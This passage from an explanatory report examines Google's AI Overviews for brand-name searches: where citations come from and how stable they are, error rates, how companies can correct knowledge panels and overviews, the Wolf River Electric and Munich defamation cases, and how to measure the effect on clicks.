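SE Ranking's figures for homepages use another denominator, the citations that went to brands' own sites. Of these, 36.8% went to homepages, 22.9% to product, service and category pages, and 11.7% to "About" and other company information pages. In the ordinary top ten results, homepages made up 71.1% of the pages from brands' own sites. Brand sites received 33.8% of all citations, so about one citation in eight went to a company's homepage (0.368 × 0.338 = 0.124).

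Of the brand pages that overviews cited, 62.2% did not rank in the top ten for the same search. The share was 92.6% for product pages and 84.6% for "About" pages. Someone who types "apple" mostly wants the homepage, so Google has little reason to fill the results with ten pages from apple.com. The additional searches that the model runs, perhaps for the company's products or history, would bring up the other pages.

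Brand searches aren't unusual in this respect. Osayande's *Only 38% of Google AI Overview Citations Come From Top 10 Pages*, which covers an Ahrefs study of searches in general, reports that 62% of cited pages ranked outside the top ten, almost the same share as SE Ranking found. In the Ahrefs study, 31% of cited pages ranked between positions 11 and 100, and another 31% ranked beyond the top 100. In July 2025, 76% of cited pages had ranked in the top ten.

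Xu and colleagues' figure of 29.8% is much lower because they compared whole websites. By their method, an "About" page on apple.com counts as present if any apple.com page is in the results. The difference matters to a company that wants to correct its description, because its website may be at the top of the results while the overview draws on an old page that hardly anyone visits.

### How long a citation lasts

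A single check of an overview's sources can be misleading. *How Stable Are AI Citations?* (Makosiewicz and Guan, 2026) tracked about 37,500 citations in five AI tools every day for 20 days. Between 50% and 83% of citations were gone the next day, but about three quarters of those came back within the 20 days. This implies that between an eighth and a fifth of all citations disappeared and did not return during the study.

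Citations that had lasted longer before disappearing were much more likely to return. Of those that had lasted at least eight days, 96% to 99% came back, while 34% to 41% of one-day citations never did. Pages that ranked well in Google and matched the question also kept their citations longer. The ranges cover ChatGPT, Copilot and other tools as well as Google's, so 83% shouldn't be quoted as the daily loss for AI Overviews.

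Mentions of a brand were more stable than links. An overview could therefore describe a company in much the same way while the sources beside it change, because many pages contain the same basic facts. A company trying to find the page behind a mistake may have to check on several days.

### How often the text is wrong

The best measurement of accuracy so far is Oumi's test, in which roughly one answer in eleven was wrong in February 2026. Oumi ran 4,326 searches, which is also the number of questions in SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions that OpenAI chose partly because its own models got them wrong. If Oumi used that set, its questions were harder than asking where Apple has its headquarters, and the error rate for a famous company might well be lower. It could be higher for a small company with few pages about it and a name similar to another firm's.

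A description also contains several claims, and any of them could be wrong. If about 4% of claims in brand overviews conflicted with their sources, as in Xu and colleagues' data, and errors were independent, a description with ten claims would have about a 34% chance of containing at least one conflict (1 − 0.96¹⁰), and one with three claims about a 12% chance. Real errors probably cluster in a few bad overviews, which would lower both figures. The new panel shows only a few lines until the reader clicks "Show more", so before then a reader is less likely to see a mistake than in the old, longer overview.

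### Competitors and bad reviews

Ahrefs tested part of Long's warning about competitors and negative reviews. According to 日高, two of the 58 overviews whose full text Ahrefs could check explicitly mentioned a competitor, and one of the 57 citation lists included a site that Ahrefs could confirm was a competitor's.

These numbers are low, but the samples are small. The true rates for similar names could be as high as about 12% for mentions and 9% for citations, by the Wilson method. Even at those rates, the overview for a famous brand would usually omit its competitors.

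However, a competitor can influence an overview without being named in it. It could sponsor a comparison article on another site, and the overview could repeat the article's criticism while citing only that site. Ahrefs' count would miss this. The count also covers only searches for a brand name alone, where competitors are least relevant. An overview could hardly answer a search for "alternatives to Salesforce" without naming competitors. Smaller companies may also be more exposed, because a single comparison article can be a large part of the information about them on the web.

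Ahrefs' figures have no bearing on bad reviews. SE Ranking found that review sites supplied only 2.7% of citations, but customers also complain on YouTube and Reddit, and journalists write about the complaints. Schwartz's December examples of overviews with "mixed opinions" confirm that overviews can include unfavourable material. Long seems to be right about reviews for at least some brands, but there is little evidence so far that competitors shape the descriptions of famous brands.

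His warning doesn't mention that Google's AI can attribute one company's alleged misconduct to another, even when nobody has written a bad review or run a campaign. This problem has caused the most serious documented harm, and companies complained of it in the two court cases described below.

### Correcting a knowledge panel

Google's procedure for correcting a knowledge panel is much older than AI Overviews. It has two stages, because a company first has to prove that it is the subject of the panel:

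1. A representative signs in to a Google account, searches for the company and selects "Claim this knowledge panel" at the bottom of the panel.
2. Google asks for proof of the connection, usually by having the representative sign in to one of the company's official accounts, such as its YouTube channel or Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners.
3. Once Google has approved the claim, the representative searches for the company again and selects the option to suggest edits.
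4. The representative picks the incorrect item, enters a correction and adds a link to a public page that supports it.
5. Google reviews the suggestion and decides whether to change the panel.

People with no connection to the company can also report an error through the panel's feedback link. Google wants public evidence for each change, even from a company that has claimed its panel. Opening hours and phone numbers are easier to fix if they come from a Business Profile, which the business can edit itself.

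The procedure works best for stored facts, because a corrected entry should stay corrected. A description that comes from Wikipedia usually has to be corrected there.

### Correcting an AI Overview

An AI Overview cannot be claimed. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes one feedback form for everyone. A user clicks the thumbs-down icon at the bottom of the overview, selects "Report a problem", chooses a category and submits the form, preferably with an explanation. The three-dot menu at the top right also leads to feedback. Google receives the user's most recent search and its results with the report, so it is important to submit the form from the search that produced the mistake.

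Google says that feedback helps it improve overviews "for everyone". Its instructions don't include a promise to reply, a deadline, or a way for a company to show that the text is about it. The form is worth using because it takes a minute, but a company that is losing customers will need to do more.

The more promising approach is to correct the pages that the overview cites. A company can update its own "About" and product pages immediately, but Google has to revisit them before the changes can affect the overview. Deda recommends keeping these pages clear and current, which is sensible because overviews cite them often. If the mistake is in a news story or a directory, the company has to ask the publisher for a correction.

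Wikipedia's rules strongly discourage companies from editing articles about themselves. Instead, a representative usually discloses the connection and proposes the change on the article's talk page, with an independent source. For a famous brand, this may be the most useful correction, because people can read Wikipedia's text in the overview as well as on Wikipedia itself.

It can be hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Makosiewicz and Guan warn site owners not to credit an edit when a lost citation returns, because so many return anyway. They recommend counting how many days a week a citation appears. The same method would work for a false statement. If the statement appeared on six days out of seven before the correction and on none in the following two weeks, the correction probably worked, but its absence on the next morning alone would be very weak evidence.

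### Keeping a site's text out of AI Overviews

Site owners can also limit how Google uses their text. Several of the controls are instructions in a page's code, and the newest is a setting in Search Console. They differ in what they cover:

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| `nosnippet` | Stops Google from using a page's text directly in AI Overviews, and removes the page's ordinary text snippet |
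| `data-nosnippet` | Does the same for a marked part of the page |
| `max-snippet` | Limits how much of the page's text Google may use |
| Google-Extended | Limits some other AI uses of a site's content, with no effect on Search |
| Search Console opt-out (July 2026) | Lets a site opt out of Google's AI features in Search |

Soldat reports in *AI Overviews Hit 43%, Familiar Brands Win* that publishers often assume all AI opt-outs work the same way, but that Google-Extended, an older control, doesn't affect their visibility in Search. The relevant control is the Search Console setting. Google has begun to put Top Stories, its row of news headlines, inside some AI Overviews. John Shehata of NewzDash, a firm that tracks search results for news publishers, thinks sites that use the setting to opt out will probably lose their place in those Top Stories too. Google hasn't confirmed or denied this.

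That risk mainly concerns news publishers. A company that wants to correct its description has a more basic problem because an opt-out covers only its own site. Google can still use Wikipedia, YouTube and every other page about the company. In SE Ranking's data, about two thirds of citations went to sites other than the brand's own. Opting out would remove the source the company controls best and give more weight to its critics. If everything else stayed the same, social and video platforms would rise from 18.1% of all citations to about 27% of those remaining, and review sites from 2.7% to about 4%.

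For the same reason, withdrawing makes sense mostly when the company's own text is the problem. If an old page lists a product the company no longer sells, `data-nosnippet` could keep that passage out of the overview without hiding the rest of the page, though correcting the page would usually be simpler.

### Which method applies to the merged panel

Google has not said how a company should correct the new panel in the right-hand column. Rijo noted in November that Google had not updated its help pages when the panel was first reported. It isn't known, for instance, whether a company that claimed its knowledge panel before the move can still suggest edits to the merged version.

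How to correct an error probably depends on which part of the panel is wrong. The fact rows resemble those in the old panels, so if they still come from the Knowledge Graph, suggesting an edit should be the way to correct them. A model writes the description, so the obvious options there are using the feedback form and correcting the cited pages. The store rating and terms of sale probably come from Google's shopping systems, where merchants have separate tools to manage their details.

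A company might have to correct the same fact twice. If the panel names the wrong chief executive in both a row and the description, Google could accept a suggested edit and fix the row while the model still takes the old name from a news article. Correcting the Knowledge Graph might also help with the description, since the model works alongside it, but Google doesn't guarantee that. The single "AI Overview" label makes it harder for a company to tell which kind of error it has found. Until Google explains this, the practical course is to use every correction method that applies and record the results.

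### Wolf River Electric's lawsuit

A company can also sue if it has lost business because of a false overview. The best-known example is Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. In September 2024 its executives found that Google's AI-generated text described the company as facing a lawsuit from the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, although the government had never sued it.

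PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Google's text cited news articles, consumer reviews and a press release from the attorney general, none of which mentioned Wolf River. The press release was about legal action against other solar companies and lenders. According to the complaint, Google's AI had mixed up those cases with Wolf River's business.

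This kind of error is the hardest to correct at its source. The cited pages contained no errors about Wolf River, so there was nothing for publishers to fix or for the company to withdraw from its own website.

The false claim also varied, with one version dating the attorney general's supposed lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. Google's autocomplete, which suggests searches as people type, offered "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and similar phrases, so people who had typed only the name could be led to the false text. Google said it had "acted quickly to fix it". Yet on 11 November 2025, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the claim about a lawsuit, so removing a false statement from one search evidently doesn't remove it from all the others.

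Wolf River Electric sued Google in a state court in Ramsey County in March 2025, and its *Summons* (2025) gave Google 21 days to answer. The company has unusually specific evidence of harm. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading Google's text, even though the chief executive had told him it was false, and a non-profit organisation ended projects worth about $174,000. Competitors also brought up the supposed lawsuit with Wolf River's potential customers. This is almost the reverse of Long's concern, because the competitors used the AI's mistake but hadn't caused it.

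Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court has tested these figures. The contracts it documented individually total about $388,000.

The latest known ruling is about which court should hear the case. Google had moved it to federal court, which large corporate defendants usually prefer. On 9 January 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Google had 30 days to request the move once it knew that more than $75,000 was at stake. It received a letter with the $24.7 million figure on 14 March 2025 but didn't file the request until 9 June. The ruling did not address whether Google had defamed the company.

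The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the case considerably stronger than earlier ones over AI-generated text, because Wolf River has evidence of financial loss and doesn't appear to be a public figure. In American law, a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A private plaintiff generally needs to prove only negligence, a standard that applies much more naturally to a company that runs a language model.

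Famous brands may not have that advantage, since courts can treat a well-known company as a public figure. So the companies most likely to appear in the new panel could find it harder to sue over its contents than a local contractor would.

### What American courts have still to settle

A central question is whether readers take an AI Overview as fact. In a brief filed in an Illinois case on 12 January, Google argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that overviews convey facts, according to a news item in Mealey's *Google* (2026). Google had some reason to expect judges to be receptive. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected the radio host Mark Walters' claim against OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received the false information from ChatGPT hadn't believed it.

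Wolf River's customers believed what they read and cancelled contracts because of it. The complaint also points out that readers had to click "Show more" to see the disclaimer. Google would also have difficulty arguing that no sensible person would rely on the text, because it states in its own documentation that it shows overviews only when it has high confidence in their quality.

Another case, brought by a person, has gone further. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to get the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false AI-generated statements dismissed. The ruling means only that the case can proceed. Nina Brown, a professor of media law at Syracuse University, told reporters that she expected AI companies to settle the cases they were likely to lose. If she is right, it may be a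 long time before an American verdict resolves the question.

### The Munich injunction

Two related German publishing companies got a result much sooner. On 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court ordered Google to stop repeating specific false statements about them. It was the first German ruling to hold Google directly responsible for an AI Overview, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

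The overviews appeared when people searched for Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond together with the word "scam". Autocomplete had suggested the word, as it had suggested "lawsuit" for Wolf River. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* explains that the overview answered "Yes" and described dubious business practices, but had confused the publishers with other companies. The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter earlier in the year, but ASIS International (2026) reports that Google didn't correct the text.

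Google relied on a legal protection for search engines. A search engine that passively lists other people's content isn't liable for it unless someone has notified it of an obvious violation and it has failed to act (UTS, 2026). The court decided that an AI Overview doesn't qualify because it is Google's own content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports part of the court's reasoning, which was that ordinary results consist of links and snippets, whereas the overviews summarised the material "in the site's own words and according to its own structure".

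The distinction between a list of links and an AI Overview is persuasive. A list leaves readers to judge each page for themselves, but no page had made these accusations against the publishers before Google's model combined its sources. A contrary ruling would have left the publishers with nobody to hold responsible, since the source pages were about other firms.

The judgment, LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), lists the statements that Google must not repeat, including that one of the publishers lured customers into subscription traps, demanded payment from people who had already paid, and ignored written enquiries. The court rejected the rest of the application. It did not order Google to make its overviews accurate in general, so another company with a similar problem would need its own order.

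The ruling is also a preliminary injunction, an order that a court can make quickly, before the full dispute is over. Google was challenging it by mid-June, as So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. If the reasoning is upheld, it should apply equally to a description in the right-hand column, which is still text written by Google's model. The fact rows could be harder to classify, because Google may only be displaying information it obtained from someone else.

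## What the change does to clicks

As of early December, nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the new layout affects clicks. Rijo wrote on 3 November that nobody outside Google knew yet. The evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns overviews in the main column for quite different kinds of searches.

### Two opposite predictions

The optimistic prediction is that companies' own sites will gain clicks wherever the overview used to appear above their link. Apple's link was probably already first, so Apple could gain only from losing a distraction below it, which should add few clicks.

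The pessimistic prediction is that the panel will keep people on Google. Someone who wants Apple's customer service number can read it there without visiting apple.com. The panel's citations can also lead people to other sites. But the panel has a button that links to apple.com, and a visit through that button is as good for Apple as any other.

The size of the effect also depends on the month used for comparison. The main column has lost an overview since October, but it is much the same as in June, when Google rarely showed overviews for searches for a name alone. The biggest difference from June is the generated text on the right. The move can therefore probably restore no more than about the number of clicks that the main-column overviews took. If a company's click-through rate fell by two percentage points when its overview arrived in September, two points is a sensible upper limit for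 the recovery.

### What overviews do in the main column

Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026), a press release from May, gives the most quoted estimate, a 58% loss of clicks for the top-ranking page. Ahrefs took 150,000 keywords with overviews and 150,000 informational keywords (searches for an answer rather than a site or product) without them. It used combined Search Console data to compare desktop click-through rates in December 2023, before AI Overviews launched, with those in December 2025.

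The 58% is a shortfall from an expected rate. The press release doesn't give the formula, but with two groups and two dates the natural method is to assume that both groups would have followed the same trend:

expected rate = earlier rate with overviews × (later comparison rate ÷ earlier comparison rate)

As an invented example, suppose both groups started at 8% and the comparison group fell to 5%. The expected rate for the keywords with overviews would then also be 5%. An actual rate of 2.1% would be 58% below the expected rate (1 − 2.1/5), but 74% below the original 8%.

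Ahrefs also writes that out of every 100 clicks that once went to top-ranking sites, Google "now keeps 58". This is too strong, because some of the missing clicks go to other sites that the overview cites, and the 58 measures a shortfall from an expected rate, not a share of the original clicks. A more basic problem is that overviews may not have caused the whole shortfall. Google chooses which searches get an overview, and it probably favours questions that a short answer can settle. Clicks on those searches might have fallen faster anyway, for instance because people took the same questions to ChatGPT.

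The estimate was 34.5% eight months earlier. The loss is smaller further down the page, at about half for the second result and nearly 20% for the tenth.

Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) tracks 5.47 million searches for 53 brands from January 2025 to February 2026. On pages with an overview, the click-through rate on unpaid results fell from 3.2% to 1.3% by December 2025, then rose to 2.4% in February. On pages without one, it rose from 2.8% to 3.2% and then to 3.8% over the same period. The formula above gives a shortfall of about 64% in December and 45% in February. The December figure is close to Ahrefs' 58%, even though the two firms used different samples, and the drop by February suggests that the effect can change a lot in two months.

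Seer labeled each search by whether it had an overview in the latest snapshot and applied that label to every earlier month. Some searches in the overview group may therefore have had no overview in January 2025, so the decline over the year could partly reflect Google adding overviews to those searches. The fixed labels also weaken Seer's suggestion that the other group improved because overviews had absorbed the searches that produced few clicks, since no search could move from one group to the other.

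Seer's figures have also changed between editions. Its earlier study, as the marketing agency Impression Digital describes it, covered 3,119 informational searches and found that the click-through rate fell from 1.76% to 0.61% on searches with overviews. It also found a 41% fall on searches without them, while the new edition shows a rise. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) points out that the rate for July 2025 was 0.57% in the older data and 1.8% in the newer chart. The newer edition covers more brands and more kinds of search, which may explain the difference.

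For a company, it matters whether the overview links to its site. Seer gives these results for informational searches:

| What the page showed | Unpaid clicks per million impressions | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| No overview | about 33,500 | 3.4% |
| An overview citing the brand's site | 20,743 | 2.1% |
| An overview not citing it | 9,445 | 0.9% |

Cited brands get more than twice as many clicks, but the citation may not be the cause. Tracy McDonald, who led the 2025 edition, said in a comment reproduced by Seer Interactive that Google may be more likely to cite brands that already attract more clicks. The pattern also reverses for transactional searches, those aimed at buying something. In December 2025, the click rate for these searches was 1.65% with a citation and 2.15% without. That sample is much smaller, but a brand search probably has more in common with a shopping search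 than with a general question.

In 2025, Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* described the total number of unpaid clicks to websites as "relatively stable" and called outside reports of dramatic declines inaccurate. Both accounts could be right, because if people search more often, the total can hold steady while each search produces fewer clicks.

*What 9 months of AI Overview data and 51,000+ tracked events reveal* (Galinos, 2026), published on the trade site Search Engine Land, also found traffic hard to interpret. It describes swings in traffic and difficulty in working out which Google feature a visit came from. It came out in August, before overviews became common in searches for a brand name alone.

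### Why a search for a name is different

These losses don't extend to searches for a company's name alone, because most people who search that way want the company's site. They can't check an order or buy a phone in a summary.

The number of clicks a company loses depends on how many people want something that the panel can supply. A company whose customers mostly want a phone number has more to lose than one whose customers need to log in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 out of every 100 people who search for a company's name want only its phone number or the name of its chief executive. If all ten found this in the panel, the company would lose at most ten clicks per hundred searches. The old knowledge panel already showed much of this information, so the extra loss from the new one should be smaller still.

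A little evidence suggests that overviews could increase clicks. Amsive, a marketing agency, reported in 2025 that brand terms had a higher click-through rate when an overview appeared, perhaps because an overview that describes a company and links to it encourages people to visit. But overviews for brand terms were rare then, and Google may have shown them mostly on searches where people were more likely to click anyway. They were also in the main column, so the result is at best a reason not to assume a loss of clicks.

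The new panel appears where the knowledge panel did, so people who ignored the right-hand column before can still ignore it. The panel's position is therefore less likely to affect clicks than its generated description, label and "Show more" button.

### What Search Console now shows

Until recently, a company couldn't see how many visits it received from AI Overviews. Ahrefs' *How to Track AI Overviews* (2026), first published in January, called accurate measurement "nearly impossible" because Google counted those clicks together with ordinary ones. On 3 June, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a separate report, but it covered only impressions, the number of times Google showed people links to a site.

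Google added clicks to Search Console's generative AI report on 1 December, according to its *Deeper insights into your Search generative AI and property group performance* (2026). The report combines AI Overviews with AI Mode, Google's conversational version of Search. According to *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026), it counts a click when a user reaches the site from a generative AI feature, and the click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions within those features.

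Google's announcement of the new data, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026), reports that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. But half is about what one would expect if AI features were neither better nor worse for a typical site.

Early checks of click-through rates had mixed results. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, looked at ten sites with 165 million impressions in AI features and about 250,000 clicks, a combined rate of 0.15%. Individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. One site supplied 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, so its rate was about 0.11%, compared with 0.66% for the other nine together. Schwartz's own publication had a rate of 0.7% in AI features and 0.4% in Search overall. Southern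 (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reports that result for ten sites combined.

Small firms may do better. Sanchez (2026), in *Search Console AI Clicks*, compared five clients of a marketing agency over three months, and all five had higher click-through rates in AI features than overall. A vehicle title service had a rate of 2.8% in AI features and 1.45% overall, and a portable storage company had 1.2% and 0.25%. Sanchez included only clients with enough AI traffic to compare. The overall rates include the AI clicks, so adding the two sets of clicks would count some visits twice.

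None of these checks separates brand searches from other searches. The new report also doesn't show how many people would have clicked an ordinary result if there had been no overview, as Wilson-Beales (2026) points out in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*. A site could gain a thousand clicks from overviews while losing two thousand from the links below them.

*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of Google's AI features to estimate how many clicks they contributed. The test also found a possible rise in clicks on the site's regular listings. If that rise was real, some of the estimated 21% came from people who would have visited anyway. The test covered only one site, though, and a company can't remove the whole panel for its name by opting out.

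The new report has further limits for a company interested in its own name:

- Google groups searches by topic and doesn't list them individually, for privacy reasons. A company therefore can't isolate its bare name with certainty.
- The definition of a click doesn't settle whether the website button in the new panel counts.
- Other software can't yet collect the figures automatically, so site owners have to export them by hand. Sanchez found about three months of click history, which reaches back to early September. A company that wants October as a baseline should save the data now in case older days disappear.

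Search Console's ordinary performance report is more useful here. It includes clicks from AI features, so it should capture visits through both the panel and the top link. In November 2025 Google began adding a filter for brand searches. According to Impression Digital, the filter uses AI to recognise searches for a company's name, misspellings of it and product names, and shows clicks, impressions, average position and click-through rate for those searches.

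That filter is useful for tracking overall brand traffic, but it would mix "apple" with "apple customer service" and "iphone". All the published examples of the new layout are for brand names alone, so a company testing the layout should select its exact name.

### A before-and-after test

A company could simply compare its desktop click-through rate before and after 31 October, when McSweeney posted about the layout. But the rate might have changed anyway because of a product launch, a scandal or the approach of Christmas. Phones offer a partial check, since they have no right-hand column. If D is the desktop rate, P is the phone rate, and 1 and 2 mark the periods before and after the move, the estimated effect is:

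effect = (D₂ − D₁) − (P₂ − P₁)

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It subtracts whatever happened on both kinds of device and attributes the rest to the desktop layout.

The dates need some care. Three full weeks from 5 to 25 October could serve as the first period and three from 2 to 22 November as the second. This leaves out the week in which people first noticed the change and stops before Thanksgiving. Going back much further than October would mix in days when many names had no overview at all. The figures below are invented, for US searches for one company's exact name:

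| Device | Period | Impressions | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 5–25 October | 40,000 | 24,000 | 60% |
| Desktop | 2–22 November | 40,000 | 25,600 | 64% |
| Phone | 5–25 October | 60,000 | 33,000 | 55% |
| Phone | 2–22 November | 60,000 | 33,600 | 56% |

The desktop rate rose by four percentage points and the phone rate by one, so the estimated effect is three points. On 40,000 desktop impressions, that is 1,200 extra clicks in three weeks.

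Chance alone could produce a small difference. The 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(the sum of p(1 − p)/n over all four rows), where p is the rate in each row and n is the number of impressions it is based on. Here that is 0.9 points, so the true effect would probably lie between about two and four points. A company with one hundredth of these impressions would have a margin of nearly nine points and couldn't distinguish the same three-point result from chance.

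The margin doesn't cover errors in the design, most obviously those caused by the uncertain rollout date. If half of a company's October searches already had the new panel, the test would detect only about half of the effect. It would also miss part of the effect if Google was still showing some people the old layout in November. A company with daily screenshots of its own results could choose better dates.

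Phones may also be a poor comparison, because Google could have rearranged phone results in the same weeks. If it moved the overview below the company's link on phones, the phone rate would rise, and subtracting that rise would hide a real gain on desktop.

Shopping habits also complicate the comparison because they can change differently on each device. In November, more people may look up a store on their phones while they are out, and more may sit down at a computer to order. Running the same calculation for the same weeks of 2025 would help account for this. If the gap between desktop and phones widened by one point that year without any new layout, the estimated effect in the example would fall from three points to two.

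Clicks and impressions should also be checked separately, because the click-through rate can fall without a loss of clicks. Seer found that the rate for informational searches with a cited brand fell from 2.52% to 1.21% between September and October 2025, yet clicks barely moved, from 398,798 to 400,271, because impressions more than doubled. Companies that buy ads on their own names should check their ad clicks as well. Search Console leaves these out, so if a company cuts its desktop advertising, more people could click the free link, and the increase could look like a benefit of the layout.

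A stronger test would compare companies. Adobe's overview was at the top of the page in September, while Apple's was further down. If the position of the company's link is what matters, companies in Adobe's situation should gain noticeably more from the move than companies in Apple's. An agency with data from a few dozen clients could check this if it had recorded where each client's overview appeared in October.
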